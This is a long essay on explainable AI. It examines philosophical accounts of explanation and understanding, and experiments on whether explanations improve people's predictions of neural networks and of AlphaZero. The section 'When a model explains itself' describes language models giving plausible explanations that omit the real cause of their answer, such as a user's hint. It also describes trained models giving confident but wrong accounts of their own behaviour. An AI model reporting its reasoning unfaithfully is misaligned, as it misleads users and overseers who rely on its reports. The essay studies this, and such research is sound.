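Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that calling networks scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, even if nobody knows what that was, but false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output.

One of Páez's reasons is that Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely summarise a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is a long conjunction of particular facts about its weights. This is a good objection to treating the weights as laws in Hempel's sense. It matters less for the wider point because, unlike a summary of past cases, the weights also determine what the network will do with new inputs.

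Páez also argues that nobody can check which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would have predicted equally well. This may be true for an outsider who sees only the outputs. But the engineers who run a network usually have a file of its weights, and they can read it even if other weights would have worked equally well. Páez adds in an earlier paper that networks involve randomness, but *Axe the X in XAI* accepts that a trained network does not behave randomly. Páez is right that even someone who could see all the weights would struggle to relate them to features of the input, but that is a difficulty about understanding, which Erasmus and colleagues already accept.

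The objection has more force against the simplified models that researchers give people. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation perfectly faithful to a model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations must be true, as Hempel required, many approximate interpretations are not explanations. People can partly avoid this problem by saying where a simple rule holds, which lets them simplify without saying anything false. For example, "The lender refuses everyone with three applications" is simple and true. It becomes false only if someone adds "and accepts everyone else", which is wrong for four combinations. For a large network, however, people may not know where a simple rule holds.

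Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI". A simplified model would then only need to be "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, and researchers would judge it by what people can do with it. Páez also warns that if we call everything that helps people understand an explanation, the word will have no definite meaning. If Páez is right, people can understand AI systems without traditional explanations, and a rule about the terms of such explanations would not limit how much people can understand.

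### Lewis's letter

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, also separates explanation from understanding, but starts from an account by the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second in a predictable way. Some philosophers who hold this view treat explaining something with a model and understanding it as the same achievement. Siegel's counterexample adapts a case from the philosopher David Lewis, who writes a letter of recommendation for someone called X. Siegel compares four statements, which can be shortened as follows, for a reader who knows nothing else about X:

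1. Lewis's letter caused X's grandchildren to exist.
2. The letter got X a job at Cornell. X met a partner there, they had children, and their children had children.
3. The letter caused X's grandchildren to exist. Lewis wrote it because X's dissertation was impressive and sent it by post, and an admirer of Lewis was on the hiring committee.
4. The letter got X a teaching job. X met Y in 1991. A and B were born. X's grandchildren were born.

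Siegel holds that all four explain the grandchildren's existence, because each gives true information about what it depended on. But only the second lets the reader see how the letter led to the grandchildren, much as a reader sees how the events of a story lead to its ending. Siegel concludes that a model must explain something to help people understand it, but that explaining it is not enough.

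The third and fourth statements are weaker evidence than Siegel suggests. Siegel says the second and third answer the same number of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. But such questions are hard to count, and the third statement leaves out everything between the job and the grandchildren. The fourth doesn't say that A and B are X's children. Someone could reply that these statements not only give less understanding but also explain less. The first statement is harder to dismiss, because it meets Woodward's standard but gives the reader no idea how a letter could produce grandchildren.

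All four statements use ordinary words, so the case is further evidence that comprehensible terms are not enough. The same seems true of a network. Anyone with its weights and a computer can change the input and recalculate the output, so by Woodward's standard the weights explain the output very well. But a person reading the calculation still can't see what any one multiplication contributes to the answer. Siegel thinks understanding requires a true explanation, whereas Páez thinks people can understand a network through a simplified model that is only roughly true.

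### An explanation that nobody can use

Defenders of step 1 can reply that an explanation nobody could use does not serve the purpose of an explanation. Wright argues that "explain" ordinarily means conveying understanding, as when parents explain to children why they must eat broccoli. Causes exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, but on Wright's view an explanation does not exist until someone produces one. Saying that brake cables explain an accident is a figure of speech, like saying that a car refuses to start.

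Wright relies partly on linguists' tests for whether a word has two meanings. "The investigator and the oxygen canisters explained the crash" sounds wrong, which suggests that people and things explain in different senses. Other tests count against a separate sense of "explanation" that refers to a cause. For example, it makes sense to say that someone could have prevented the cause of a fall, but not that they could have prevented the explanation of it. Wright concludes that "explanation" has no such sense.

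In *Representing and Explaining*, Bokulich objects that Craver wants a theory that distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, but if explanations are causes, the theory would have to distinguish good causes from bad ones, which makes no sense. Bokulich also argues from the way scientists work, because they choose how to represent what they are explaining. They have built hundreds of models of water, none of which reproduces all the main properties of the liquid. One group improved its model by moving the electric charges away from their realistic positions in the molecule. For Bokulich, an explanation has to satisfy constraints from the world, from the context of the inquiry, and from the aim of furthering human scientists' understanding.

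These are good reasons not to call a brake cable an explanation. They have less force against Erasmus and colleagues, whose explanations are texts that someone has to write. A list of weights that helps nobody fails Bokulich's last constraint, but it might still be an explanation, though a bad one. Step 1 needs the stronger premise that something which cannot improve understanding is not an explanation at all. That is fairly plausible for a trace that no human could ever use, but less plausible for one that researchers could later turn into something readable.

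### How much depends on the word "explanation"

Sheredos (2019), in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, argues that the two sides mean different things by "explanation" and that neither can forbid the other's use. The paper replies to Wright and Van Eck's *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. One of their examples is a hurricane that explains a loss of life and that *The Times* reported on Tuesday. They deny that "the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life" is literally true. Sheredos answers that if the event itself is the explanation, it doesn't matter how anyone describes it.

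Sheredos would judge each sense of "explanation" by how well it helps philosophers analyse science. Craver's sense may suit single events, such as one neuron firing once, while explanations of why neurons typically fire need representations. A trace of one output also concerns a single event, but people who ask about an AI system often want to know what it does in general.

Some of the disagreement is substantive rather than verbal. Hempel required explanations to be true, but Wilkenfeld's definition allows false ones. If a hospital gives patients a clear but false story about how its classifier works, it matters that the story is false, whether or not anyone calls it an explanation.

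Much of the dispute over the comprehensible-terms claim, though, seems to be verbal. The claim is about what makes a system more explainable, and explainability here is relative to an audience. A list of weights could explain an output in Hempel's sense without making the classifier more explainable to a patient. Someone who holds the claim could give up the word "explanation" and say that only terms humans understand can increase a person's understanding of an AI system. Rejecting step 1 does not refute that version, whose truth depends on step 2 and on what counts as understanding a system better.

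## What counts as understanding an AI system better

To test whether an explanation must use terms people understand in order to improve their understanding of an AI system, researchers need a way to measure that understanding. The easiest way is to ask people how well they understand the system, but people often feel that they understand something when they don't.

### The feeling of understanding

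The philosopher Charles Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding leads people to accept explanations but is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be good. Alchemists surely had this feeling too. The physician Galen was presumably as satisfied as any modern scientist when he traced melancholy to black bile, and so was Ptolemy when he concluded that the changing length of the day made sense only if the earth lay at the centre of the universe.

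Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, the tendency to think after an event that one could have foreseen it. The feeling can do harm, because people who have it may stop looking for a better explanation. But it accompanies good theories as well as bad ones. Darwin found natural selection very satisfying, and the physicist Jean Perrin wrote of his wonder that quite different ways of measuring molecules gave the same numbers. Trout thinks the feeling is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate, which makes it little help in judging whether an explanation is accurate.

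Psychologists have found that the feeling of understanding misleads most people, who think they know how things work in far more detail than they do. This illusion is separate from ordinary overconfidence and is especially strong for complicated causes and effects. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists are prone to it too. An AI system involves a great many causes and effects, so people will probably overestimate how well they understand one.

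### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers who distrust the feeling of understanding often look instead at what a person can do. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, proposes that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation happens in the mind, but its practical effects determine which representations count as understanding.

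Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, develops the idea with the example of a husband understanding his wife. If he has a good representation of her, he can work out why she got angry when he reorganised the kitchen, predict what she would do in other situations, and choose a birthday present she will like. Similarly, a loan officer who has grasped the lender's points rule can work out what the decision would be for an applicant with one fewer house move.

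This account doesn't mention explanation, so someone who defines explanation by understanding can use it without circularity. It doesn't mention words either, and Søndergaard would accept almost any representation that gives the right result, including a diagram or imagining oneself in another person's position. So the account fits the loose reading of the comprehensible-terms claim much better than the strict one.

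How well someone has to manipulate a representation to count as understanding something depends on the purpose. In Wilkenfeld's example, a student scores 4 on an advanced high-school calculus test. That clearly counts as understanding calculus for a summer job, but clearly not for becoming a professor of mathematics. For the same reason, nobody can say how well a person understands an AI system without saying what the person wants to do with it.

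*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* divides understanding into comprehension, or knowing that something is so, and enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. For example, a student might study a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a block of instructions and lowering a counter by one each time. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the block repeats as long as the counter is above zero. A student with deep comprehension also notices that the program prints "1 bottles". A student with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, and one with deep enabledness can rewrite the program so that it prints "1 bottle".

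The article describes comprehension as knowledge that people can put into words. The claim that an explanation must use terms humans understand would therefore be easier to defend for comprehension than for enabledness. A student might learn to change the starting number by watching someone else do it, without having a term for the part of the program that repeats. But the article also says that the two kinds of understanding depend on each other, and that people usually need some comprehension to perform complex actions. This is a conceptual model rather than an experimental result, but it seems right for most of what people want to do with AI systems.

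Some XAI researchers go further and describe understanding entirely as a set of abilities. They distinguish six, which tend to become more demanding further down the list. For a system that ranks job applicants, these are:

- recognising what a piece of information stands for, such as that a number is an applicant's rank
- assessing whether the ranking is reasonable
- predicting how the system will rank a given applicant
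- intervening, either by changing an application to improve its rank or by changing the system
- explaining what led to the ranking
- designing a system that meets given requirements, which involves specifying how it works and not merely training a network.

Of these abilities, recognising is the closest to step 2, the premise that a representation helps only someone who comprehends its terms. A chart won't help a hiring manager much if they can't tell what its colours stand for. But some of the other abilities don't depend on any explanation. A careers adviser who has seen many applications succeed and fail may predict the rankings well without reading an account of how the system works.

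Critics object that a person can have either understanding or ability without the other. An engineer who could neither speak nor move might understand a system but be unable to explain or repair it. Wilkenfeld avoids this problem by requiring only mental manipulation. A person can also repeat an explanation without grasping it, or predict by luck which of two outputs a system will give. Defenders reply that a careful test can catch both, by asking people to put the explanation in their own words and to predict a wide range of cases. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure understanding, because abilities can be evidence of understanding without being the same thing. They are much better evidence than how confident people feel.

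For a given audience, purpose and set of tasks, then, researchers can estimate

gain in understanding = score with the explanation − score without it.

If the comprehensible-terms claim is true, this gain will be above zero only when the explanation uses terms that the audience understands. If the converse is true, the gain will be above zero whenever the explanation uses such terms.

### Tests of ability

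The most common test asks people to predict what a system will do. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hase and Bansal distinguished two versions of it in 2020. In forward simulation, the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the system would do if the input were changed. Counterfactual simulation is usually more informative, because in forward simulation the explanation may reveal the output. It also identifies people who have learnt a rule that works only most of the time. For instance, someone who relies on a cut-off at two card applications will think that house moves never matter to the lender.

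Other tests check whether people can find faults. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) repeats an example from the developers of LIME, a method that marks which patches of an image matter most to a classifier's decision. A classifier reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but LIME highlighted the snow. The wolves in the training photographs happened to be standing in snow, so the classifier would fail on other sets of photographs. A person who notices this can foresee the classifier's errors. LIME's developers also tested intervention by asking people to improve a classifier after seeing explanations of its decisions.

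Prediction tests are weaker when the system is usually right, because a person who knows the correct answer to a question can guess that the system will give it, without learning anything from the explanation. Comparing scores with and without the explanation removes much of this problem, and including cases where the system is wrong also helps. Researchers often save money by using language models instead of people as the predictors. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can bypass the explanations, so their scores may be a poor measure of how good the explanations are.

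Good scores on one test don't guarantee good scores on another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects prediction tests with the broader aim of knowing when a model is likely to be correct and what its limitations and biases are. Someone could predict a hiring system's rankings very accurately and still not notice that they are unfair. A developer who knows which part of the system makes the rankings unfair might be poor at predicting how a particular applicant will rank.

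### Simplified models that are partly false

Some critics argue that explaining a complicated system with a simpler model gives people only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the simpler model doesn't do the same calculation as the system and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably gives people no significant understanding of the system. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

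LIME shows why the premises are true. To explain why a bank's network refused a loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, changes details such as the salary or debt, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results, to the network's outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies that are more like the original application. The features with the largest effects in this formula become the explanation. The network itself doesn't use a linear formula, and its outputs may differ from the formula's, particularly for applications very different from the original.

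Scientists learn from models like this all the time. The ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*,

relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. It treats the molecules as though they took up almost no space and exerted no forces on each other, which is false. A more complicated equation corrects for this, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases that they didn't before. Fleisher's other example is more extreme. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own hunts, and biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a model in which there are infinitely many bats and they reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove the complications of chance and limited resources, so that biologists can see the long-term benefit of returning favours.

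Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher describes three things that they do:

- They make a model simple enough for people to follow.
- They flag what makes no important difference, by setting its effect to an obviously false value such as zero.
- They remove some real causes so that people can concentrate on others.

LIME does all three, according to Fleisher. Its formula is simple, it greys out unimportant parts of an image, and it considers only small changes to the input, which are often the ones a loan applicant could make. None of this proves that a false model is a useful idealisation, since anyone can invent a simple model that is plainly wrong, so Fleisher also requires ordinary signs of success, such as accurate predictions.

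This is a convincing reply to the claim that a partly false model can't help people understand. The comparison is weaker for flagging, which works only if people know the value is false. A physicist knows that molecules exert forces on each other, but a loan applicant who sees a chart of the three most important features may well believe that nothing else had any effect.

An idealisation becomes an error when it gives the wrong answer to a question the person needs answered. A model of the lender that ignores house moves does no harm to an applicant with three card applications, because the lender will refuse them in any case. But an applicant with two card applications and two moves would get the loan with one move fewer, and the model would not show this. With a large network, it is often hard to know which questions a simplified model will answer correctly. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME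 and SHAP, another popular method for measuring feature importance, often rank different features as most important to the same decision. Attackers can also make some of these methods give misleading results. Fleisher shows that simplified models can improve understanding, but someone still has to test whether a particular model does.

Philosophers also disagree about whether accuracy matters in its own right. Søndergaard quotes a case from Stephen Grimm in which a refrigerator breaks down because of a short circuit, and someone unplugs it for fear of fire. You then find it warm and unplugged, and think it stopped because it was unplugged. Many philosophers would say that you don't understand what happened, because your explanation is false. Søndergaard thinks that truth matters to understanding only because it makes a representation more usable, while Wilkenfeld came to treat accuracy and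 usability as separate standards. The two views will usually lead to the same judgment of an explanation of an AI system, because a false explanation tends to fail some practical test, just as the refrigerator still won't work when someone plugs it back in.

### Do familiar terms suffice?

Recent experiments have tested whether people understand a system better when they also get a clear account of it in ordinary English. This is a more realistic test of the converse than a printout of a network's arithmetic, which nobody offers as an explanation.

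In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) took seven charts and images from explainable AI (XAI) methods, about topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write a plain-language guide to each. Then 128 people recruited online rated all seven with the guides and all seven without, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 without the guides and 3.96 with them. Trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios and were largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

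This is good evidence that plain language makes people feel that they understand more. It isn't evidence that they do understand more, because nobody in the experiment had to predict an output or find a fault. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the guide to the circuit boards ended by stating that images of this kind had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the images, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in felt understanding, so if people are wrong about how much they understand, their trust may be misplaced too.

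A second experiment measured both confidence and ability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the related one whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, in ordinary English.

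| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| **Correct predictions** | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The volunteers became much more confident but made only about two more correct predictions in every hundred. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest and uneven, and with so few participants it could be due to chance. The largest gain, from 76% to 82%, was on questions to which the researchers had added background facts. On questions that contradicted an assumption in the original, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

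The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. The volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. At other times, the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed, or it included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Every word in these explanations was familiar, but the explanations helped only when they conveyed what determined GPT-4's next answer.

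So the converse claim looks false for realistic explanations too. Ordinary language can greatly raise people's confidence while hardly raising their ability. But it can also help. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall, and a study in which written explanations from language models helped radiologists make more accurate diagnoses. These encouraging results concern how well people did their jobs, which can differ from how well they understood the AI system. For example, an inspector can find more faults because a heat map shows where to look, without knowing why the system highlighted that spot.

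Neither experiment tested whether an explanation must use terms that people understand. Hong and Roth's volunteers read only ordinary English, and Truss and colleagues compared charts with the same charts plus text, so neither experiment could show whether people would score higher when given terms they did not understand.

### When a model explains itself

In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4 generated explanations for volunteers who were trying to understand GPT-4 itself. People increasingly get explanations this way, because anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. But a model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it is faithful to the process that produced the answer. Hong and Roth cite earlier studies in which researchers could alter a model's stated reasoning without changing its answer.

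Suppose a user hints that the answer to a question is "yes", and the model says "yes" because of the hint. It then gives a fluent argument from the facts and doesn't mention the hint. The argument might be a good one, and its wording wouldn't reveal the omission. A researcher could discover the omission by removing the hint and asking again. If the answer changes, the explanation left out what caused the original answer. The same test works for other causes, but only if the researcher already suspects them.

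*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies what-if tests to explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five language models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, read transcripts of another model's behaviour and predicted what it would do if someone changed the prompt. Also reading that model's own explanation did not improve their predictions. The researchers then trained the models under study to give better explanations. This helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the trained models' answers to what-if questions were specific and confident but often wrong. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers similarly gave up a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail.

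*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compares predictions of models' behaviour made with and without the models' explanations of themselves, and finds that the explanations help. The comparison covers seven domains and some of the most capable models. The paper also reports that models have an advantage in explaining themselves because they have some privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. The two papers may not conflict, since a model might explain its ordinary decisions fairly well but do badly on its strange ones, where people most need reliable explanations.

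It is also unclear how far such results apply to people. Hong and Roth also had two language models predict the answers of three models, including GPT-4. On average, explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The volunteers, who predicted only GPT-4, gained two points. On the questions that both answered, the language model and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A model's explanation of itself may therefore contain useful information that human readers fail to use, even though they know all the words.

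## Understanding gained from examples, pictures and models without words

Step 2 of the argument is that a representation improves a person's understanding only if the person comprehends its terms. If "terms" means words, a single case in which someone comes to understand something better through a wordless representation would refute this step. Philosophers have described such cases in astronomy, and researchers have since run experiments with neural networks that come close to them.

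### A mechanical model of the planets

On most nights, Mars is slightly further east against the stars than it was the night before. About every two years it slows down, moves westward for a couple of months, and then turns eastward again. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion. Mars seems to go backwards because Earth, which has a shorter orbit and travels faster, is overtaking it, just as a slower car seems to go backwards when you pass it on a motorway.

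A person could also learn this from an orrery, a mechanical model in which balls circle a central sun at the right relative speeds. The philosopher Peter Lipton used this example in "Understanding without Explanation" (2009). As Khalifa reports in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton thought people who watch the model may learn what causes retrograde motion and still be unable to put it into words. "Yet their understanding is real," he wrote. He made a similar claim about a scientist who comes to understand a complicated machine by becoming expert at using it.

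Lipton identified understanding with certain kinds of knowledge that explanations give people, such as knowing what caused something or whether it had to happen. If he is right, people might gain understanding without an explanation. He also held that an explanation must be explicit, whereas people can have tacit understanding, which they cannot state.

*Scientific Understanding* (Elgin, 2010), a review of the book that contains Lipton's chapter, lists four of his routes to understanding without explanation. Most of them have little to do with vocabulary. For example, Galileo's thought experiment shows that heavy and light objects must fall at the same rate without showing why, but Galileo could describe it in ordinary words. Apart from the orrery and the machine, the most relevant case is one Lipton took from the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which scientists learn from worked examples to recognise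 which new problems are similar, often without being able to say what the similarity is.

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) rejects Lipton's conclusion and argues that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. On that view, a person who watches the orrery has either grasped an explanation without words or not understood retrograde motion at all. One way to test their understanding is to set the planets in new positions and ask which way Mars would seem to move. If the person is right nearly every time, and can also work out what would happen if Earth were the slower planet, it is hard to deny that they have understood something. They do need to know that one of the balls stands for Earth, and someone may have to tell them, but a person can know that and still have no idea why Mars seems to turn back.

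People want explainable systems because they want to understand them. A defender of the comprehensible-terms claim could agree with Lipton that the orrery is not an explanation, and conclude that it has nothing to do with explainability. This would protect the claim, but with the serious drawback that a device that helped people understand a system would not count as making it more explainable.

### Explanation as the standard

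Khalifa accepts that the people in Lipton's examples understand, but argues that explanation is still the ideal by which to judge their understanding. Khalifa claims that for every way of understanding something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. In the planetary case, Andrew has learned from an orrery why retrograde motion occurs but can't put it into words. Belle has learned the same thing and can also use the orrery to explain it to others. Unlike Andrew, Belle therefore knows which words refer to which causes.

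It is doubtful that this means Belle understands the planets better. If she and Andrew do equally well on every new arrangement of the model, her extra knowledge seems to be knowledge of English. If she learned to give the same talk in Finnish, she would know more words, but nobody would say that she now understood Mars better. Khalifa points out that students often complain that their essays don't show how much they understand, and that these complaints tend to be unconvincing. They probably are, but one reason is that the teacher has only the essay to judge by, whereas anyone can test Andrew with the orrery.

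The comparison also depends on Belle having everything Andrew has, plus speech. Someone who had only read about retrograde motion might well understand it better after watching an orrery, but that would not make orreries the ideal of understanding.

Khalifa has a second answer for people who don't think knowing the words counts. Suppose Dan knows that flipping a switch makes an object oscillate, and flips it in front of other people to show them this. Khalifa argues that if they know what his gestures mean, he has improvised a sign language and explained the oscillation. This answer is more convincing than the first, and it deals with Lipton's examples by allowing explanations without speech. But it doesn't support the strict reading, on which an explanation must use words the audience already understands. Either Andrew understands without an explanation, or people can use the orrery and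 the switch to explain things without words.

Khalifa suggests finding the better explanation by imagining someone who has tacit understanding and can also say what they know. This is easy for the planets because astronomers already have the words. For something inside a neural network, there may not yet be anyone who, like Belle, can put that understanding into words.

### Guessing what a unit responds to

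Image-recognition networks contain thousands of units, each of which responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could learn what a unit responds to from images alone. They used GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into categories.

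In the main task, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, and were told whether they were right. Other researchers have used similar prediction tests for explanations in words, but those tests ask participants to predict the network's final answer rather than the activity of a unit inside it.

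The example images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels so that the unit responds more strongly. Many researchers had used synthetic images to study networks, and Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with the photographs.

| | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
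| **First experiment (10 people)** | 92% | 82% |
| **Second experiment (23 people)** | 91% | 72% |

People who saw no example images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident and took about 3.7 seconds less when they answered correctly. A single strongly activating photograph raised accuracy to 73%, compared with about 65% for a single synthetic image. Experts on such networks did no better than laypeople.

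These results show that an explanation can improve people's predictions without containing words, but people may still need words in their own thinking. A participant who sees nine photographs of striped things will probably think "stripes" and look for stripes in the new photographs. A weaker form of step 2 could then still be true, in which the person has to find familiar words even if the explainer doesn't supply them.

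The difficult units are better evidence against that weaker form. To Borowski and colleagues, the easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while some of the difficult ones seemed to respond to features that match no human concept. They write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they don't know how the participants did it. Four participants said they did best with synthetic images when they trusted their first gut feeling. This suggests that some people learned something they couldn't have described, though the evidence is only a few remarks and the researchers' own impressions of the images.

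Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes, so a participant needed only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. If the strongly activating photographs all show dogs on grass, someone who thinks the unit responds to grass will usually pick the right photograph even if the unit responds to dogs. The lender's table in the earlier example lists every possible case, so it doesn't have this weakness.

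In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. For every network, people again did better with photographs than with synthetic images. They were right about 80% of the time with photographs, but their accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs were less extreme. The newer, larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

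Another problem is that people can sometimes answer correctly by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. If the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the new photographs, the other photograph is probably the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Guessing would have given 50%, but people scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another.

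Even so, most of the improvement remains. With the original images, people had scored 83% and 80% for these two networks, well over 20 percentage points higher. And someone who learns that a unit doesn't respond to corn understands the unit a little better. Khalifa, too, counts ruling out a wrong explanation as part of understanding.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that nobody can pass by elimination. In one, people click on the part of a new image where they think a feature appears. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features are patterns of activity, rather than single units, that the researchers extracted from six networks with a method meant to isolate one concept at a time. The better people could locate a network's features, the better they tended to describe them. A defender of words would expect this correlation, but it is based on only six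 networks.

Individual features can still differ from the average. Colin and colleagues note that a feature may appear in a predictable place "yet defy verbal description", and they show features that people located well but described poorly. A second AI system scored the descriptions by how well they matched the images, so some of the low scores may be wrong. But if even a few of them are accurate, people can sometimes predict what a part of a network will do without being able to say what it responds to, much like Andrew with the orrery.

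### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Many of GoogLeNet's units respond to things that people can already name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

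Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network represents it as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. For any position, the numbers in one layer form a list *z*, and the direction is a list of weights *v* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

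To find a concept, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at each step:

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse).

If a plan was meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also preferred solutions that used few of the numbers, so that the concept would contain as little irrelevant information as possible. Nobody had to specify the concept beforehand. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

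This produced many candidates, including some that applied to only one position and some that people already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. The first was *teachability*. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

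The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers for positions from AlphaZero's own games and from games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero set than from the grandmaster set. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. The filter is a reasonable test of whether a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but it can't establish that no human has ever had the idea.

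Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. They first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random, and never gave the grandmasters a name for any concept.

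| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The last column is calculated from the raw scores, but Schut and colleagues give the last two changes as 16 and 6. Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

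In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out better. Without it, White would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's moves.

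Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical ideas that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive goals. The words are familiar, but the description would fit a great deal of good chess, and the researchers admit it may not fully capture the concept. The positions seem to have taught the grandmaster something more specific, as Kuhn says worked examples do for scientists.

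### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues call their small study a proof of concept. They compared the machine students with a group that learned from random positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters, who might have improved just as much after studying any of AlphaZero's more surprising games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. Each grandmaster also had different concepts and only a few puzzles for each, so one or two unusually easy puzzles could account for much of a player's gain.

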